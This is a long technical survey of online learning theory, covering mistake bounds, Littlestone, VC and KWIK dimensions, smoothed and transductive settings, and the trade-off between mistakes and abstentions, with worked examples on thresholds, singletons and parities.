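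Many classes have no mistake bound because they include rules that behave as thresholds. Intervals on the continuous line are one example, since intervals that share a distant right end behave this way. Alon, Livni and colleagues note that thresholds are the one-dimensional case of half-spaces, which are rules that label an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. Half-spaces underlie popular methods such as kernel machines and neural networks. An adversary can play the bisecting game against any of these methods by choosing inputs along a line that crosses the boundary.

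An adversary can force unlimited mistakes on half-spaces only if it may present inputs as close to the boundary as it likes. Ben-David and colleagues consider half-spaces with a margin, where all inputs lie within distance 1 of some point on the boundary and at least μ from the boundary itself. The number of mistakes is then at most 1/μ², even in a space with infinitely many dimensions. The limit is 100 mistakes for a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.01. To rely on this limit, the designer needs to know that the margin exists, which can't be determined from the class of rules alone.

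The staircase also keeps its shape if inputs and rules swap places. This turns a class into its dual, in which each input acts as a rule and each rule as an input. A class and its dual therefore either both have finite Littlestone dimension or both have infinite dimension. Hodges's bounds allowed the dimension of a class to be doubly exponential in that of its dual. Hatami and Lalov reduce this to a single exponential, at most 1.5 × 9ᵈ for a dual of dimension d. Any such bound must grow exponentially, since the class of all rules on 2ᵈ inputs has dimension 2ᵈ and its dual has dimension d. Hatami and Lalov first proved a weaker bound, and ChatGPT generated the proof of the stronger one after Yuval Filmus gave it their paper. They then checked and rewrote the proof.

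### What happens when no rule fits every label

All the bounds so far assume the realizable case, where some rule in the class makes no mistakes. Without such a rule, the goal is low regret, which is achievable only if the adversary must fix each label before seeing the learner's guess. Otherwise, even if the class contains just two rules, always 0 and always 1, the adversary can make the learner wrong in all T rounds, while the better rule is wrong in at most half of them.

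Under this restriction, Littlestone dimension still determines whether learning is possible. Ben-David and colleagues construct a set of experts, each of which runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm but reverses its predictions in a particular set of at most d rounds. Every rule in the class agrees throughout with the expert that reverses exactly the predictions the algorithm would get wrong if that rule were correct. There are at most roughly Tᵈ experts, and a standard method of weighting their advice gives an expected regret of at most √(½ d T ln T). Ben-David and colleagues also show that every learner has a regret of at least √(dT/8) on some sequence. The adversary produces such a sequence by walking down a mistake tree, staying at each input for T/d rounds and choosing each label by a coin flip. The learner is right half the time on average, while the best rule in hindsight predicts the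 majority label at every input.

By these formulas, the unavoidable regret for a class of dimension 10 over a million rounds is between about 1,100 and 8,300 mistakes, compared with a total of 10 mistakes in the realizable case. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues later removed the logarithm from the upper bound, proving that the optimal regret grows like √(dT).

Random errors in the labels do less damage. Suppose a correct rule exists, but each label the learner sees is wrong with a probability of at most 25%. For a class of 1,024 rules, Ben-David and colleagues' bound gives an expected total of at most 52 wrong predictions, however long the run. But they also show that for singletons, an infinite class, noise can make the expected number of mistakes grow like log T, although a learner can avoid making more than one mistake when every label is correct.

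### A limited number of mistakes at unknown times

Even with perfect labels, a finite Littlestone dimension does not determine when the mistakes will happen. Littlestone noted that an adversary can repeat one input as often as it likes before presenting another that the learner cannot yet label. A singleton learner may correctly answer 0 for a million rounds and make its only mistake in the next one. The correct answers show that the earlier inputs were easy, but they do not rule out a later mistake.

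A learner that must answer in every round cannot guarantee zero mistakes unless the class has only one rule. For larger classes, it must be able to decline to answer, and the number of rounds in which it declines can be far larger than the Littlestone dimension.

A small dimension is most useful when the learner is very likely to survive each mistake. If a class has dimension 10 and correct actions are safe, a 99% chance of surviving all ten mistakes requires each mistake to have at most about a 0.1% chance of being catastrophic. For a class of dimension 1, that chance can be as high as 1%.

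## What does finite VC dimension guarantee about the total number of mistakes?

Many learners never face an adversary who can choose every input freely. Finite VC dimension does limit the total number of mistakes if the inputs are independent and random, if they are smoothed, or if the learner knows the whole list in advance, although the limit grows slowly with the number of rounds. In each case below, the learner has no mentor but sees the correct label after every round. Unless stated otherwise, some rule in the class labels every input correctly.

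### Independent random inputs

Suppose a learner has seen n labeled inputs, drawn independently from one distribution, and must predict the label of another input drawn the same way. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1994 that if the labels are given by a function in a class of VC dimension d, the learner can predict the new label with an error probability of at most d/(n + 1), whatever the distribution.

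Their learner uses a *one-inclusion graph*, which *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) describes. The learner takes all n + 1 inputs, including the new one, and lists every string of labels that the class produces on them. It then draws an edge between any two strings that differ on exactly one input and gives every edge a direction. The n known labels match either one string or two. If only one string matches, the new label is certain. If two match, they differ only on the new input, so an edge joins them, and the learner predicts the label in the string that the edge points to.

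This prediction is wrong only if the arrow leads away from the correct string. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches a proof that one can always choose the directions so that at most d arrows leave each string. If we hid each of the n + 1 labels in turn and asked the learner to predict it from the others, the learner would therefore be wrong at most d times. Since the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the newest is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the error probability is at most d/(n + 1).

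Thresholds on three inputs produce the strings 000, 001, 011 and 111, which form a chain. If every arrow points to the string with more 1s, at most one arrow leaves each string, and the learner answers 1 whenever both labels are possible. If the correct string is 001, for example, the learner errs only when the middle label is hidden. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) points out that the error bound depends on how densely the edges connect the strings, and VC dimension matters because it caps this density.

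In round t the learner has t − 1 labeled examples, so its error probability is at most d/t. Adding this up over T rounds gives at most d(1 + ln T) expected mistakes. For thresholds, where d = 1, the sum over a million rounds is about 14.4, compared with 500,000 expected mistakes on the random bisecting sequence. For a class of VC dimension 10, the sum is about 144.

The proof uses only the fact that every order of the inputs is equally likely, not the distribution itself. So the bound also holds if an adversary chooses all the inputs and their labels but must present them in random order. The learner makes at most 3.6 expected mistakes on 20 bisecting midpoints in random order, whereas an adversary can force a deterministic learner to make 20 in the original order. *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (Livni and Singla, 2026) cites recent work showing that VC dimension also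 governs this random-order setting in general.

### Does the total ever stop growing?

A learner might make only finitely many mistakes on any one distribution even if the upper bound grows with T. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) note in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that the best achievable worst-case error with n examples is of order d/n. But the worst distribution may be different for each n.

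The following calculation checks this directly for thresholds, with the threshold and all inputs drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. It was derived for this report and is not a published result.

At the start of round t, the t − 1 earlier inputs, the new input and the threshold are t + 1 random points on the line. The learner cannot infer the new label from the earlier ones only if the new input and the threshold are neighbours, with no earlier input between them. The t + 1 points form t(t + 1)/2 pairs, of which t are neighbours, so the new input and the threshold are neighbours with probability 2/(t + 1).

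When it happens, the new input has landed in the gap between the highest input labeled 0 and the lowest input labeled 1, with the ends of the line standing in for a missing label. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that gap. The best guess is 1 in the upper half of the gap and 0 in the lower half. This guess is almost always right near the ends and right half the time in the middle, and on average it is wrong a quarter of the time. The best possible error probability in round t is therefore

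2/(t + 1) × 1/4 = 1/(2(t + 1)).

Over a million rounds, this adds up to about 6.7 expected mistakes. The one-inclusion learner that answers 1 whenever it is unsure is wrong in half of the unsure rounds instead of a quarter, so it makes about 13.4 expected mistakes, close to the general bound of 14.4.

Even for the best learner, each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 1.15 expected mistakes. The sum of 1/(2(t + 1)) grows without bound, so the average number of mistakes exceeds any cap once T is large enough. Since this is an average over thresholds, every learner then has some threshold for which its expected number of mistakes exceeds the cap.

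For other classes the total stays finite. Bousquet and colleagues fix the distribution first and ask how fast the error falls as the number of examples grows. They prove that, apart from a few classes with only one or two rules, every class falls into one of three cases. The error falls exponentially, it falls like 1/n, or no rate, however slow, holds for every distribution.

The exponential case occurs exactly when the class has no *infinite mistake tree*, a single tree whose branches never end. The error after n examples is then at most Ce⁻ᶜⁿ for some positive numbers C and c. These errors add up to a finite total, but C and c depend on the distribution, so the learner may not know the total.

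A class can have mistake trees of every finite depth without having an infinite one. One example is the class of thresholds that start at a whole number, with whole-number inputs. Once an input m has the label 1, only m thresholds remain possible. A learner that answers 0 until it sees its first 1 and then uses halving makes at most 1 + log₂ m mistakes. This number is finite on every sequence, but an adversary can make it arbitrarily large by starting with a large enough m. On the real line, every interval between two points has a midpoint, so the threshold tree is infinite.

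Bousquet and colleagues show that the same condition matters against an adversary. A class has no infinite mistake tree if and only if some learner makes finitely many mistakes on every sequence that the class can label correctly. The learner may not be able to tell in advance when its last mistake will come. On random inputs, the round of the last mistake is random, and they point out that nothing limits how late it may be.

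A class's VC dimension does not determine whether the total number of mistakes is finite. Both kinds of threshold class have VC dimension 1, but only the one on whole numbers guarantees a finite number of mistakes. Some classes with infinite VC dimension also guarantee this. Bousquet and colleagues divide the inputs into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more inputs, and their class contains every rule that labels one block arbitrarily and answers 0 everywhere else. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. But the first label of 1 identifies the block, and after that only the unseen inputs in that block have unknown labels. A learner that answers 0 on new inputs therefore makes at most k mistakes, where k is the number of inputs in the block.

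### Smoothed inputs

*Smoothed analysis* is the study of adversaries that choose only a distribution for each input. Plaut and colleagues trace it to Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng. They credit Nika Haghtalab, Tim Roughgarden and Abhishek Shetty with showing in 2024 that finite VC dimension is enough for sublinear regret on smoothed inputs.

The restriction matters because the bisecting adversary needs to hit an ever smaller gap. While the gap is longer than σ, the adversary can still place every input inside it, so the first few rounds may go much as before. After 20 rounds of bisection, the gap is shorter than one millionth. If σ is 0.1, an input then lands in the gap with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, whatever distribution the adversary chooses. The adversary would have to wait at least 100,000 rounds on average for the next hit, and each hit near the middle halves the gap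 again.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives a full proof that the expected number of mistakes is at most of order d log T + 1/σ. The paper describes this bound as folklore, meaning that specialists knew it but it had no standard reference.

The proof replaces the class with a finite list of rules. For every rule in the class, the list contains one that disagrees with it only on inputs whose total baseline probability is at most 1/T. For thresholds, a fine enough grid is such a list. In general, a class of VC dimension d has such a list with at most (41T)ᵈ rules.

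Some rule on the list is therefore almost the same as the correct rule. Smoothing can multiply the probability of the region where they disagree by at most 1/σ, so they disagree in each round with probability at most 1/(σT). Over T rounds, the near-correct rule is expected to make at most 1/σ mistakes. This step requires the correct rule to be fixed from the start, because otherwise the adversary could move the region of disagreement after seeing the inputs.

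The learner does not know which rule on the list is the near-correct one, so it uses a standard method for weighting their advice. This method makes at most about 1.58 times as many expected mistakes as the best rule on the list, plus 1.58 times the natural logarithm of the number of rules. The total comes to at most

1.58 × (1/σ + d ln(41T)).

For thresholds with σ = 0.1, this is about 44 mistakes in a million rounds and 54 in a billion.

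If σ is small, the 1/σ term dominates. Suppose the engineer's valve-testing rig sets each pressure with a random error spread evenly over a thousandth of the full range. The inputs are then smoothed with σ = 0.001, and the formula allows about 1,600 mistakes in a million rounds.

The limit is this high largely because the learner in the proof need not know σ. A learner that knows σ can use a finer list of rules, at least one of which disagrees with the correct rule on at most a σ/T share of the baseline probability. (This calculation is new here but follows the same steps as the proof.) That rule makes at most one mistake in expectation, and the list has at most (41T/σ)ᵈ rules. For the valve, the limit drops from about 1,600 mistakes to 40. It also grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ, so an engineer who can measure the rig's random error can guarantee far fewer mistakes.

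No learner can prevent the expected number of mistakes from growing with T. The adversary may choose uniform random inputs in every round, since they satisfy the smoothness limit for every σ, and the learner then cannot avoid 6.7 expected mistakes in a million rounds. When no rule fits every label, typical regret bounds grow roughly like √T instead of log T.

### Inputs announced in advance

In the transductive setting, the learner knows the full list of inputs before the first round, but the adversary still chooses each label after seeing the learner's guess. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of mistakes on n inputs in this setting can grow in only three ways.

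| Class | Mistakes on n announced inputs |
|---|---|
| Infinite VC dimension | n |
| Finite VC dimension, infinite Littlestone dimension | grows like log n |
| Finite Littlestone dimension | stays below a constant |

If the VC dimension is infinite, the adversary announces n inputs that the class shatters. Every labeling of these inputs is possible, so the adversary can declare every guess wrong, even though the learner knows the inputs in advance.

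If the VC dimension is a finite d, the class can label the n announced inputs in only a limited number of ways. The halving algorithm, run over these labelings, makes fewer than a constant times d log(n/d) mistakes. For thresholds on a million inputs, the limit is 19 mistakes, and an adversary can force all 19 by presenting midpoints level by level. For a class of VC dimension 10 on the same number of inputs, the limit is 177.

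The lower bound for all other classes in the middle row uses the threshold patterns that every class of infinite Littlestone dimension contains. The adversary lists the inputs of such a pattern in the same order as the midpoints and can force a mistake at every level. *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024) gives the example of half-spaces, whose worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to T in the ordinary game but only like log T if the learner knows the inputs in advance.

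In the bottom row, Littlestone dimension limits the mistakes even without an announcement, but how much an announcement could reduce that limit was unclear for 30 years. Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* that an adversary can always force at least a constant times √L mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension. They also construct classes for which a constant times √L is enough. Earlier results had left a range from about log L to two-thirds of L.

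Their adversary forces a mistake only if each possible label for the next input agrees with at least a small fraction ε of the remaining rules. Otherwise it declares the majority label, because forcing a mistake when nearly all the rules agree might leave a single rule and end the game.

The set starts with 2ᴸ rules, and the announced list contains enough inputs to narrow it to one by the end. Each forced mistake can shrink the set by at most a factor of 1/ε, where ε is roughly 2^(−√L), and the other rounds hardly shrink it. Narrowing the set to one rule therefore takes about √L forced mistakes.

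The learner benefits only if it sees the list. Chase and colleagues note that an adversary that fixes the sequence in advance without revealing it can still force L mistakes on a deterministic learner.

Using the list can also take a lot of computation. On a million inputs, a class of VC dimension 10 may produce about 10⁵³ strings, too many to count votes one by one. A learner can avoid listing them if it has an oracle, a subroutine that finds rules fitting given data. But *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning* (2026) proves that a polynomial number of oracle calls is not enough in general for guarantees of this kind, unless the number also grows with the dimension of the class.

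If no rule fits every label, the unavoidable regret is much larger. Hanneke and colleagues show that on n announced inputs it is at least of order √(dn), where d is the VC dimension, and exceeds that by at most a factor of about √(log n). For thresholds, a million announced inputs thus lead to a regret on the order of 1,000, compared with 19 mistakes when some rule fits every label.

### A random preview of the sequence

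Access to a full schedule is a strong assumption. In the setting Livni and Singla study, the adversary first fixes the whole sequence of inputs and labels. The learner sees only a random fraction p of the rounds before it starts, and the remaining rounds follow in the adversary's order. The labels need not fit any rule in the class.

Livni and Singla prove that the best achievable regret is of order d/p + √(dT). The √(dT) term comes from labels that no rule fits, and would arise even with random inputs. The d/p term comes from the adversary's control over the order of the inputs.

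Thresholds show where 1/p comes from. If one threshold fits every label, it lies between two neighbouring previewed inputs, one labeled 0 and the other 1 (unless it lies beyond all of them). On each side of the threshold, an average of about 1/p hidden inputs lie between it and the nearest previewed input. Only these inputs have uncertain labels, so the learner makes at most about 2/p mistakes in expectation. With a 1% preview, that is 200 mistakes, however long the sequence is. But the number of previewed labels must grow with the sequence, from 10,000 for a million rounds to 10 million for a billion.

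In the general case, a preview of 0.1% of a million rounds reduces the regret for thresholds to order √T, or about 1,000. A larger preview hardly improves this. A learner that trained one rule on the preview and ignored all later labels would have regret of order T^(3/4), about 32,000, up to logarithmic factors. The learner in the proof uses the preview's inputs and their positions but not its labels, so an unlabeled sample of future inputs would be enough for this result. Livni and Singla do not claim that their method runs in reasonable time for every class.

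### Slow growth and fatal mistakes

The next table shows how the number of mistakes grows for thresholds on the line. The first row gives the expected total for any learner against the random bisecting sequence, and the last row gives the expected total for the best learner when the threshold is also uniform. The row for announced inputs gives the exact worst case for a deterministic learner, and the other two rows give upper bounds on the expected total.

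| Inputs | 1,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bisecting sequence | 500 | 500,000 | 500 million |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.1 | 33 | 44 | 54 |
| Announced in advance | 9 | 19 | 29 |
| Independent, any distribution | 7.5 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| Independent and uniform | 3.2 | 6.7 | 10.2 |

Under any of the restrictions, finite VC dimension makes the total number of mistakes grow very slowly, but gives no fixed limit that holds for every T. All of these totals are far too high if a single mistake is fatal, and the early rounds are the most dangerous. In the uniform example, the best learner is expected to make about one mistake in its first ten rounds and half of its 6.7 mistakes in the first 1,200 or so.

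This suggests letting the learner practise where mistakes do no harm. If the inputs are independent, the effect of practice can be calculated from the same sums. In the uniform example, a learner that practises for N rounds and then works for N rounds makes 0.35 expected mistakes while working, whether N is a thousand or a million. Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 50 practice rounds per working round. For a class of VC dimension 10, the general bound guarantees 0.01 only after about 1,000 practice rounds per working round.

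When each mistake is fatal, subconstant regret requires the expected number of mistakes during real work to go to zero, so the number of practice rounds must grow faster than the number of working rounds. The practice inputs must also come from the same distribution as the real ones. For example, a million practice rounds with uniform inputs would narrow the gap to about two millionths on average, but the bisecting adversary could then start bisecting inside that gap.

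## What does it cost to make no mistakes at all?

A learner that may abstain can avoid mistakes altogether by leaving every input it might get wrong to somebody else. Its performance is then measured by how often it abstains. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) compares such a learner to a general practitioner who refers a patient with puzzling symptoms to a specialist. The referral takes time and money, but a wrong diagnosis can be catastrophic.

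In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) used the term "reliable learning" for learning that replaces mistakes with "I don't know." In their setting, a teacher breaks a Boolean circuit into parts and teaches one part per lesson from random examples. The version that matters here lets an adversary choose the inputs. It comes from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), which gave the KWIK model its name.

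### The KWIK model

The environment picks a correct rule from the class and then chooses inputs without restriction. In each round, the learner either predicts the label or abstains. If it abstains, it sees the correct label. The learner fails if it makes a single wrong prediction, and its number of abstentions must stay below a bound that does not depend on the length of the run.

Li, Littman and Walsh motivate the model with an agent that looks for the lowest-cost of three paths through a graph. Each edge has a known vector of three numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. On the middle path, the agent finds that an edge with vector [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. If it just picks weights that fit these data, it may choose 1, 1 and 1. It then estimates the other two paths at 14 each and keeps taking the middle path for 13, although the top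 path costs 12. An agent that separates what its data determine from what it has guessed can deduce that [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are, and that the cost of [0, 0, 1] is still undetermined. An edge with that vector is on the top path, so the agent has a reason to try it.

### When a learner that is never wrong has to abstain

With yes/no rules and correct labels, a learner that must never make a mistake has to abstain on exactly those inputs where the rules in the version space disagree. If all the rules agree on an input, their answer is correct, because the correct rule is one of them. If two rules disagree, each label is correct under some rule that fits everything the learner has seen, so any answer could be wrong, including one chosen by a coin flip.

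Li, Littman and Walsh call this learner the enumeration algorithm. Each abstention removes at least one rule from the version space, so with N rules the learner abstains at most N − 1 times. It also never abstains twice on the same input, so it can't abstain more times than there are different inputs.

In one example, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them. The owner sees which patrons are present and wants to predict whether a fight will break out. With ten patrons, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs to abstain at most 89 times.

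The *KWIK dimension* of a class is the length of the longest sequence of labeled inputs in which some rule in the class fits all the labels and, at every step, the rules that fit the earlier labels disagree on the next input. An adversary can force exactly this many abstentions, since the learner has no better strategy than enumeration.

Li, Littman and Walsh left open whether any dimension of a class could yield such bounds. For yes/no rules, a suitable one is the *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy had introduced to analyse algorithms for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown payoffs. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) study its yes/no version in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*. They fix a base rule and look for the longest list of inputs in which each input has a second rule that disagrees with the base rule there but agrees with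 it on all earlier inputs. If the base rule is correct, both rules are in the version space when the input arrives, so the learner has to abstain. Conversely, if the surviving rules disagree on every input in a run, any rule that survives the whole run can serve as the base rule. The yes/no eluder dimension therefore equals the KWIK dimension.

The KWIK dimension is never smaller than the Littlestone dimension. A learner that guesses whenever the enumeration algorithm would abstain makes at most one mistake per abstention, so the KWIK dimension is also a mistake bound. It can be much larger because a mistake tree must be deep on every path, while an adversary needs only one long path to force abstentions. A learner that abstains predicts no label, so the adversary doesn't have to contradict one.

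### Three classes of the same size

The three classes below each contain 1,024 rules. A *parity* rule on ten bits selects some of the positions and outputs 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. For example, the rule that selects the first and third positions outputs 1 on 1000000000 and 0 on 1010000000.

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | KWIK dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 1,023 points | 1 | 10 | 1,023 |
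| Singletons and the always-0 rule, on 1,023 inputs | 1 | 1 | 1,023 |
| Parities of 10 bits | 10 | 10 | 10 |

We already have the first two values for thresholds and singletons. The adversary can force 1,023 abstentions on thresholds by presenting the grid from top to bottom and labeling every point 1. At each point, exactly one remaining threshold gives 0, the one that starts just above it, so the learner has to abstain. The label then removes only that threshold. After 1,023 points, one threshold is left. No class of 1,024 rules can force more abstentions than this.

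On singletons, a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on each new input instead of answering 0 until its first mistake, because any new input might be the one labeled 1. The adversary presents the inputs in turn and labels each one 0. Each label rules out one singleton rule, so the learner abstains 1,023 times before it learns that the correct rule always answers 0.

Parities behave differently because one label can rule out half the class. A rule outputs 1 on an input with a single 1 exactly when it selects that position. Since a rule can select any set of positions, the ten such inputs are shattered, and the VC dimension is at least 10. The Littlestone dimension is at most 10 because there are 1,024 rules, and the VC dimension cannot exceed it, so both equal 10.

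For the KWIK dimension, we add inputs bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Labels add in the same way, so if 1100000000 has the label 1 and 0110000000 has the label 0, their sum 1010000000 must have the label 1. Whenever a new input is a sum of earlier ones, the learner knows its label. Otherwise, half of the remaining parities label it 0 and half label it 1, so the learner abstains, and the true label then rules out half of them. Ten abstentions reduce 1,024 parities to one. Li, Foster and colleagues prove the same limit of ten abstentions by noting that at most ten inputs can be independent, meaning that none is a sum of the others.

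Ten is also the lowest value possible for a class of this size. As long as at least two rules remain, some input separates them. An adversary can present that input and choose the label that keeps at least half of the remaining rules, so it takes at least ten rounds to get from 1,024 rules to one. Of the three classes, the one with the largest VC dimension therefore has the lowest value for learning without error, while the two with VC dimension 1 have the highest value possible for any class of 1,024 rules.

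A class with a high VC dimension can still require many abstentions. Suppose we add 1,023 new inputs to the parities. One rule answers 0 on all of them, and each of the other rules answers 1 on its own new input and 0 on the rest. The class still has 1,024 rules and VC dimension 10, but an adversary that presents the new inputs can force a learner that makes no mistakes to abstain 1,023 times.

The number of rules is no better a guide. The grid of 1,023 points has about 500 times as many interval rules as threshold rules. But the intervals include every singleton, so their KWIK dimension is at least 1,023, and it can't be higher because there are only 1,023 inputs to abstain on.

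Allowing a small chance of failure hardly reduces the number of abstentions for singletons, according to a calculation made for this report. The full definition in *Knows What It Knows* permits a failure probability δ for the whole run. Suppose δ is 1% and every label so far has been 0. If the learner answers 0 on the next input with a probability above 1%, it will fail too often in the case where that input is the exceptional one. It therefore has to abstain almost 99% of the time at each of the 1,023 inputs, which is about 1,013 abstentions in expectation.

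### Threshold patterns and singleton patterns

Thresholds and singletons reach 1,023 in different ways, and between them they account for every class with a large KWIK dimension.

A *singleton pattern* of length m consists of a base rule in the class, m inputs, and m other rules, each of which differs from the base rule on exactly one of these inputs. The *star number* of the class is the length of its longest singleton pattern. Li, Foster and colleagues credit this definition to Hanneke and Yang, who used it to study active learning, where the learner picks examples from a pool to be labeled. The star number tightly determines how many labels such a learner needs in the worst case.

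The other cause is the threshold pattern, the staircase described earlier. Li, Foster and colleagues also define this pattern relative to a base rule. The first rule in the pattern differs from the base rule on all m inputs, the second on all but the first input, the third on all but the first two, and so on.

Let S be the longest singleton pattern for a given base rule, T the longest threshold pattern and E the longest run of disagreements. They prove that

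max(S, T) ≤ E ≤ 4^max(S, T).

The lower bound holds because both kinds of pattern are runs of disagreements. The upper bound uses Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that any large enough structure must contain. In a run of disagreements, the rule attached to each input agrees with the base rule on all earlier inputs, but its output on later ones can be anything. We draw a point for each input and a line between every two points. The line is red if the earlier input's rule agrees with the base rule on the later input, and blue otherwise. A set of points with only red lines between them is a singleton pattern, because each rule differs from the base rule only on its own input. A set with only blue lines is a threshold pattern. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that a large enough drawing contains a set of points of any given size whose lines are all the same colour.

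The bound is loose for the classes in the table, where the longest pattern is as long as the longest run. Thresholds have a threshold pattern of length 1,023 but no singleton pattern longer than 2. (Li, Foster and colleagues give the value 2 with the always-0 rule as the base, but that base gives only 1. A value of 2 requires the base to be a threshold inside the grid, whose two neighbours each differ from it on one point.) Singletons have a singleton pattern of length 1,023 and no threshold pattern longer than 2.

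The exponential gap does occur for other classes. Li, Foster and colleagues show that for every N there is a class with KWIK dimension N in which neither kind of pattern is longer than a constant times log N. Their proof picks rules at random and shows that some choice works, so it does not provide a natural example. A class with only short patterns can therefore still require many abstentions, but the KWIK dimension is finite exactly when neither kind of pattern can be arbitrarily long. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates this equivalence for classes of policies.

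A finite Littlestone dimension excludes arbitrarily long threshold patterns. So if a class has a finite mistake bound but requires unlimited abstentions, the cause must be singleton patterns, which are common. Li, Littman and Walsh pointed out that rules of the form "all of these conditions hold" are exponentially harder to learn in the KWIK model than when mistakes are allowed.

Suppose a panel has 20 switches, and an alarm goes off if at least one of certain unknown switches is on. A learner that is allowed to be wrong makes at most 20 mistakes while learning which switches matter. There are 184,756 ways to turn on exactly ten switches. Under the base rule, all 20 switches matter, so the alarm goes off for every one of these settings. For each setting, there is another rule under which only the ten switches that are off matter. This rule predicts no alarm for that setting but an alarm for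 all the others, because any other choice of ten includes at least one of those switches. The settings therefore form a singleton pattern of length 184,756, and an adversary can force that many abstentions from a learner that must never be wrong.

Half-spaces have both problems. Li, Foster and colleagues note that half-spaces have infinite star number, threshold dimension and eluder dimension. Any number of points placed on a circle show the singleton pattern, because a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest.

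### Random inputs help with thresholds but not with singletons

An adversary has to order the inputs carefully to force 1,023 abstentions on thresholds. If the inputs are random instead, the learner abstains far less often. In the uniform example from the previous section, it abstains in round t with probability 2/(t + 1), the chance that the earlier labels don't determine the new one. Over a million rounds, this adds up to about 27 expected abstentions, roughly four times the 6.7 expected mistakes of the best learner that always answers.

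For singletons on the same line, random inputs do not help. A million uniform draws are almost certainly all different, and any of them could be the one input where the answer is 1. If the correct rule always answers 0, the learner abstains on all million draws, while a learner that always answered 0 would have made no mistakes.

Both classes have VC dimension 1, so even on independent random inputs, a finite VC dimension does not limit how often a learner must abstain to avoid mistakes. (Both calculations follow directly from the rule for when to abstain and were made for this report.)

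### Allowing a few mistakes

If most mistakes are survivable, it may be better to allow a few in exchange for fewer abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, allow the learner up to k mistakes and study how much this reduces the number of abstentions. In their model, the learner sees the correct label after every round, even when it abstains.

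Suppose the learner is allowed one mistake (k = 1) and starts with N rules. At each step, it counts how many rules in the version space give each answer. If the smaller group has fewer than √N rules, it predicts the larger group's answer. Otherwise it abstains, and the label removes at least √N rules, so it abstains this way at most √N times. If a prediction is wrong, fewer than √N rules remain, and the learner can switch to enumeration, which adds fewer than √N abstentions. The total is at most 2√N abstentions, or 64 for 1,024 rules. Adjusting the cutoff along the way can reduce this to about √(2N), or 45. For k mistakes, the bound is (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)).

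Sayedi and colleagues compare a permitted mistake to an extra egg in the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, a person has to try the floors from the bottom up. A second egg lets them skip floors, because if the first breaks, they can use the second to search the skipped floors one by one.

A short recursion, derived for this report, gives the exact number for 1,024 thresholds. Let S(n) be the largest number of thresholds for which one permitted mistake and n abstentions are enough. With no abstentions, S(0) = 3, because an adversary can force two mistakes on four thresholds.

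Now suppose the learner has n abstentions left. It can safely predict the larger group's answer if the smaller group has at most n + 1 rules, since it could then finish by enumeration after a mistake. The adversary's best choice is an input on which the smaller group has n + 2 rules, just too many to guess. The learner abstains, the adversary keeps the larger group, and the learner must handle that group with n − 1 abstentions. This gives

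S(n) = S(n − 1) + n + 2 = (n + 2)(n + 3)/2.

Since S(42) = 990 and S(43) = 1,035, the learner needs 43 abstentions for 1,024 thresholds. One permitted mistake has saved 980 of them.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) give a general theory of this trade-off in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. Their dimension is the total number of abstentions and mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner allowed at most k mistakes. With k = 0, it is the KWIK dimension. When k is at least the Littlestone dimension, the two dimensions are equal and the learner need not abstain. On each disputed input, their optimal learner predicts 0, predicts 1 or abstains, whichever gives the smallest worst-case total from there on.

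For N thresholds, the total number of abstentions and mistakes is the largest t for which there are at most N ways to choose k + 1 or fewer of t items. When k = 1 and N = 1,024, t is 44, which matches the 43 abstentions and one mistake. The threshold figures in the next table come from this formula. The last column assumes that correct actions and abstentions are safe, that each mistake has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the learner makes all the mistakes it is allowed.

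| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, thresholds | Abstentions, singletons | Abstentions, parities | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 43 | 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 81% |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 73% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35% |

For parities, every disputed input halves the class whether the learner abstains or guesses, so a permitted mistake saves exactly one abstention. For singletons, one mistake saves all 1,023 abstentions. Whether the saving justifies a 10% risk of catastrophe depends on how harmful an abstention is. On the worst-case figures for thresholds, permitting the first mistake is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is less than 9,800 times as harmful as an abstention, which is plausible for a misrouted delivery but hardly for a medical device.

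For some classes, allowing more mistakes does not gradually reduce the number of abstentions. Zhang and Chaudhuri consider rules that single out at most l inputs from an infinite set. An adversary can force unlimited abstentions from a learner allowed l − 1 mistakes, but a learner allowed l mistakes never needs to abstain. For thresholds on the continuous line, no finite number of permitted mistakes guarantees a finite number of abstentions.

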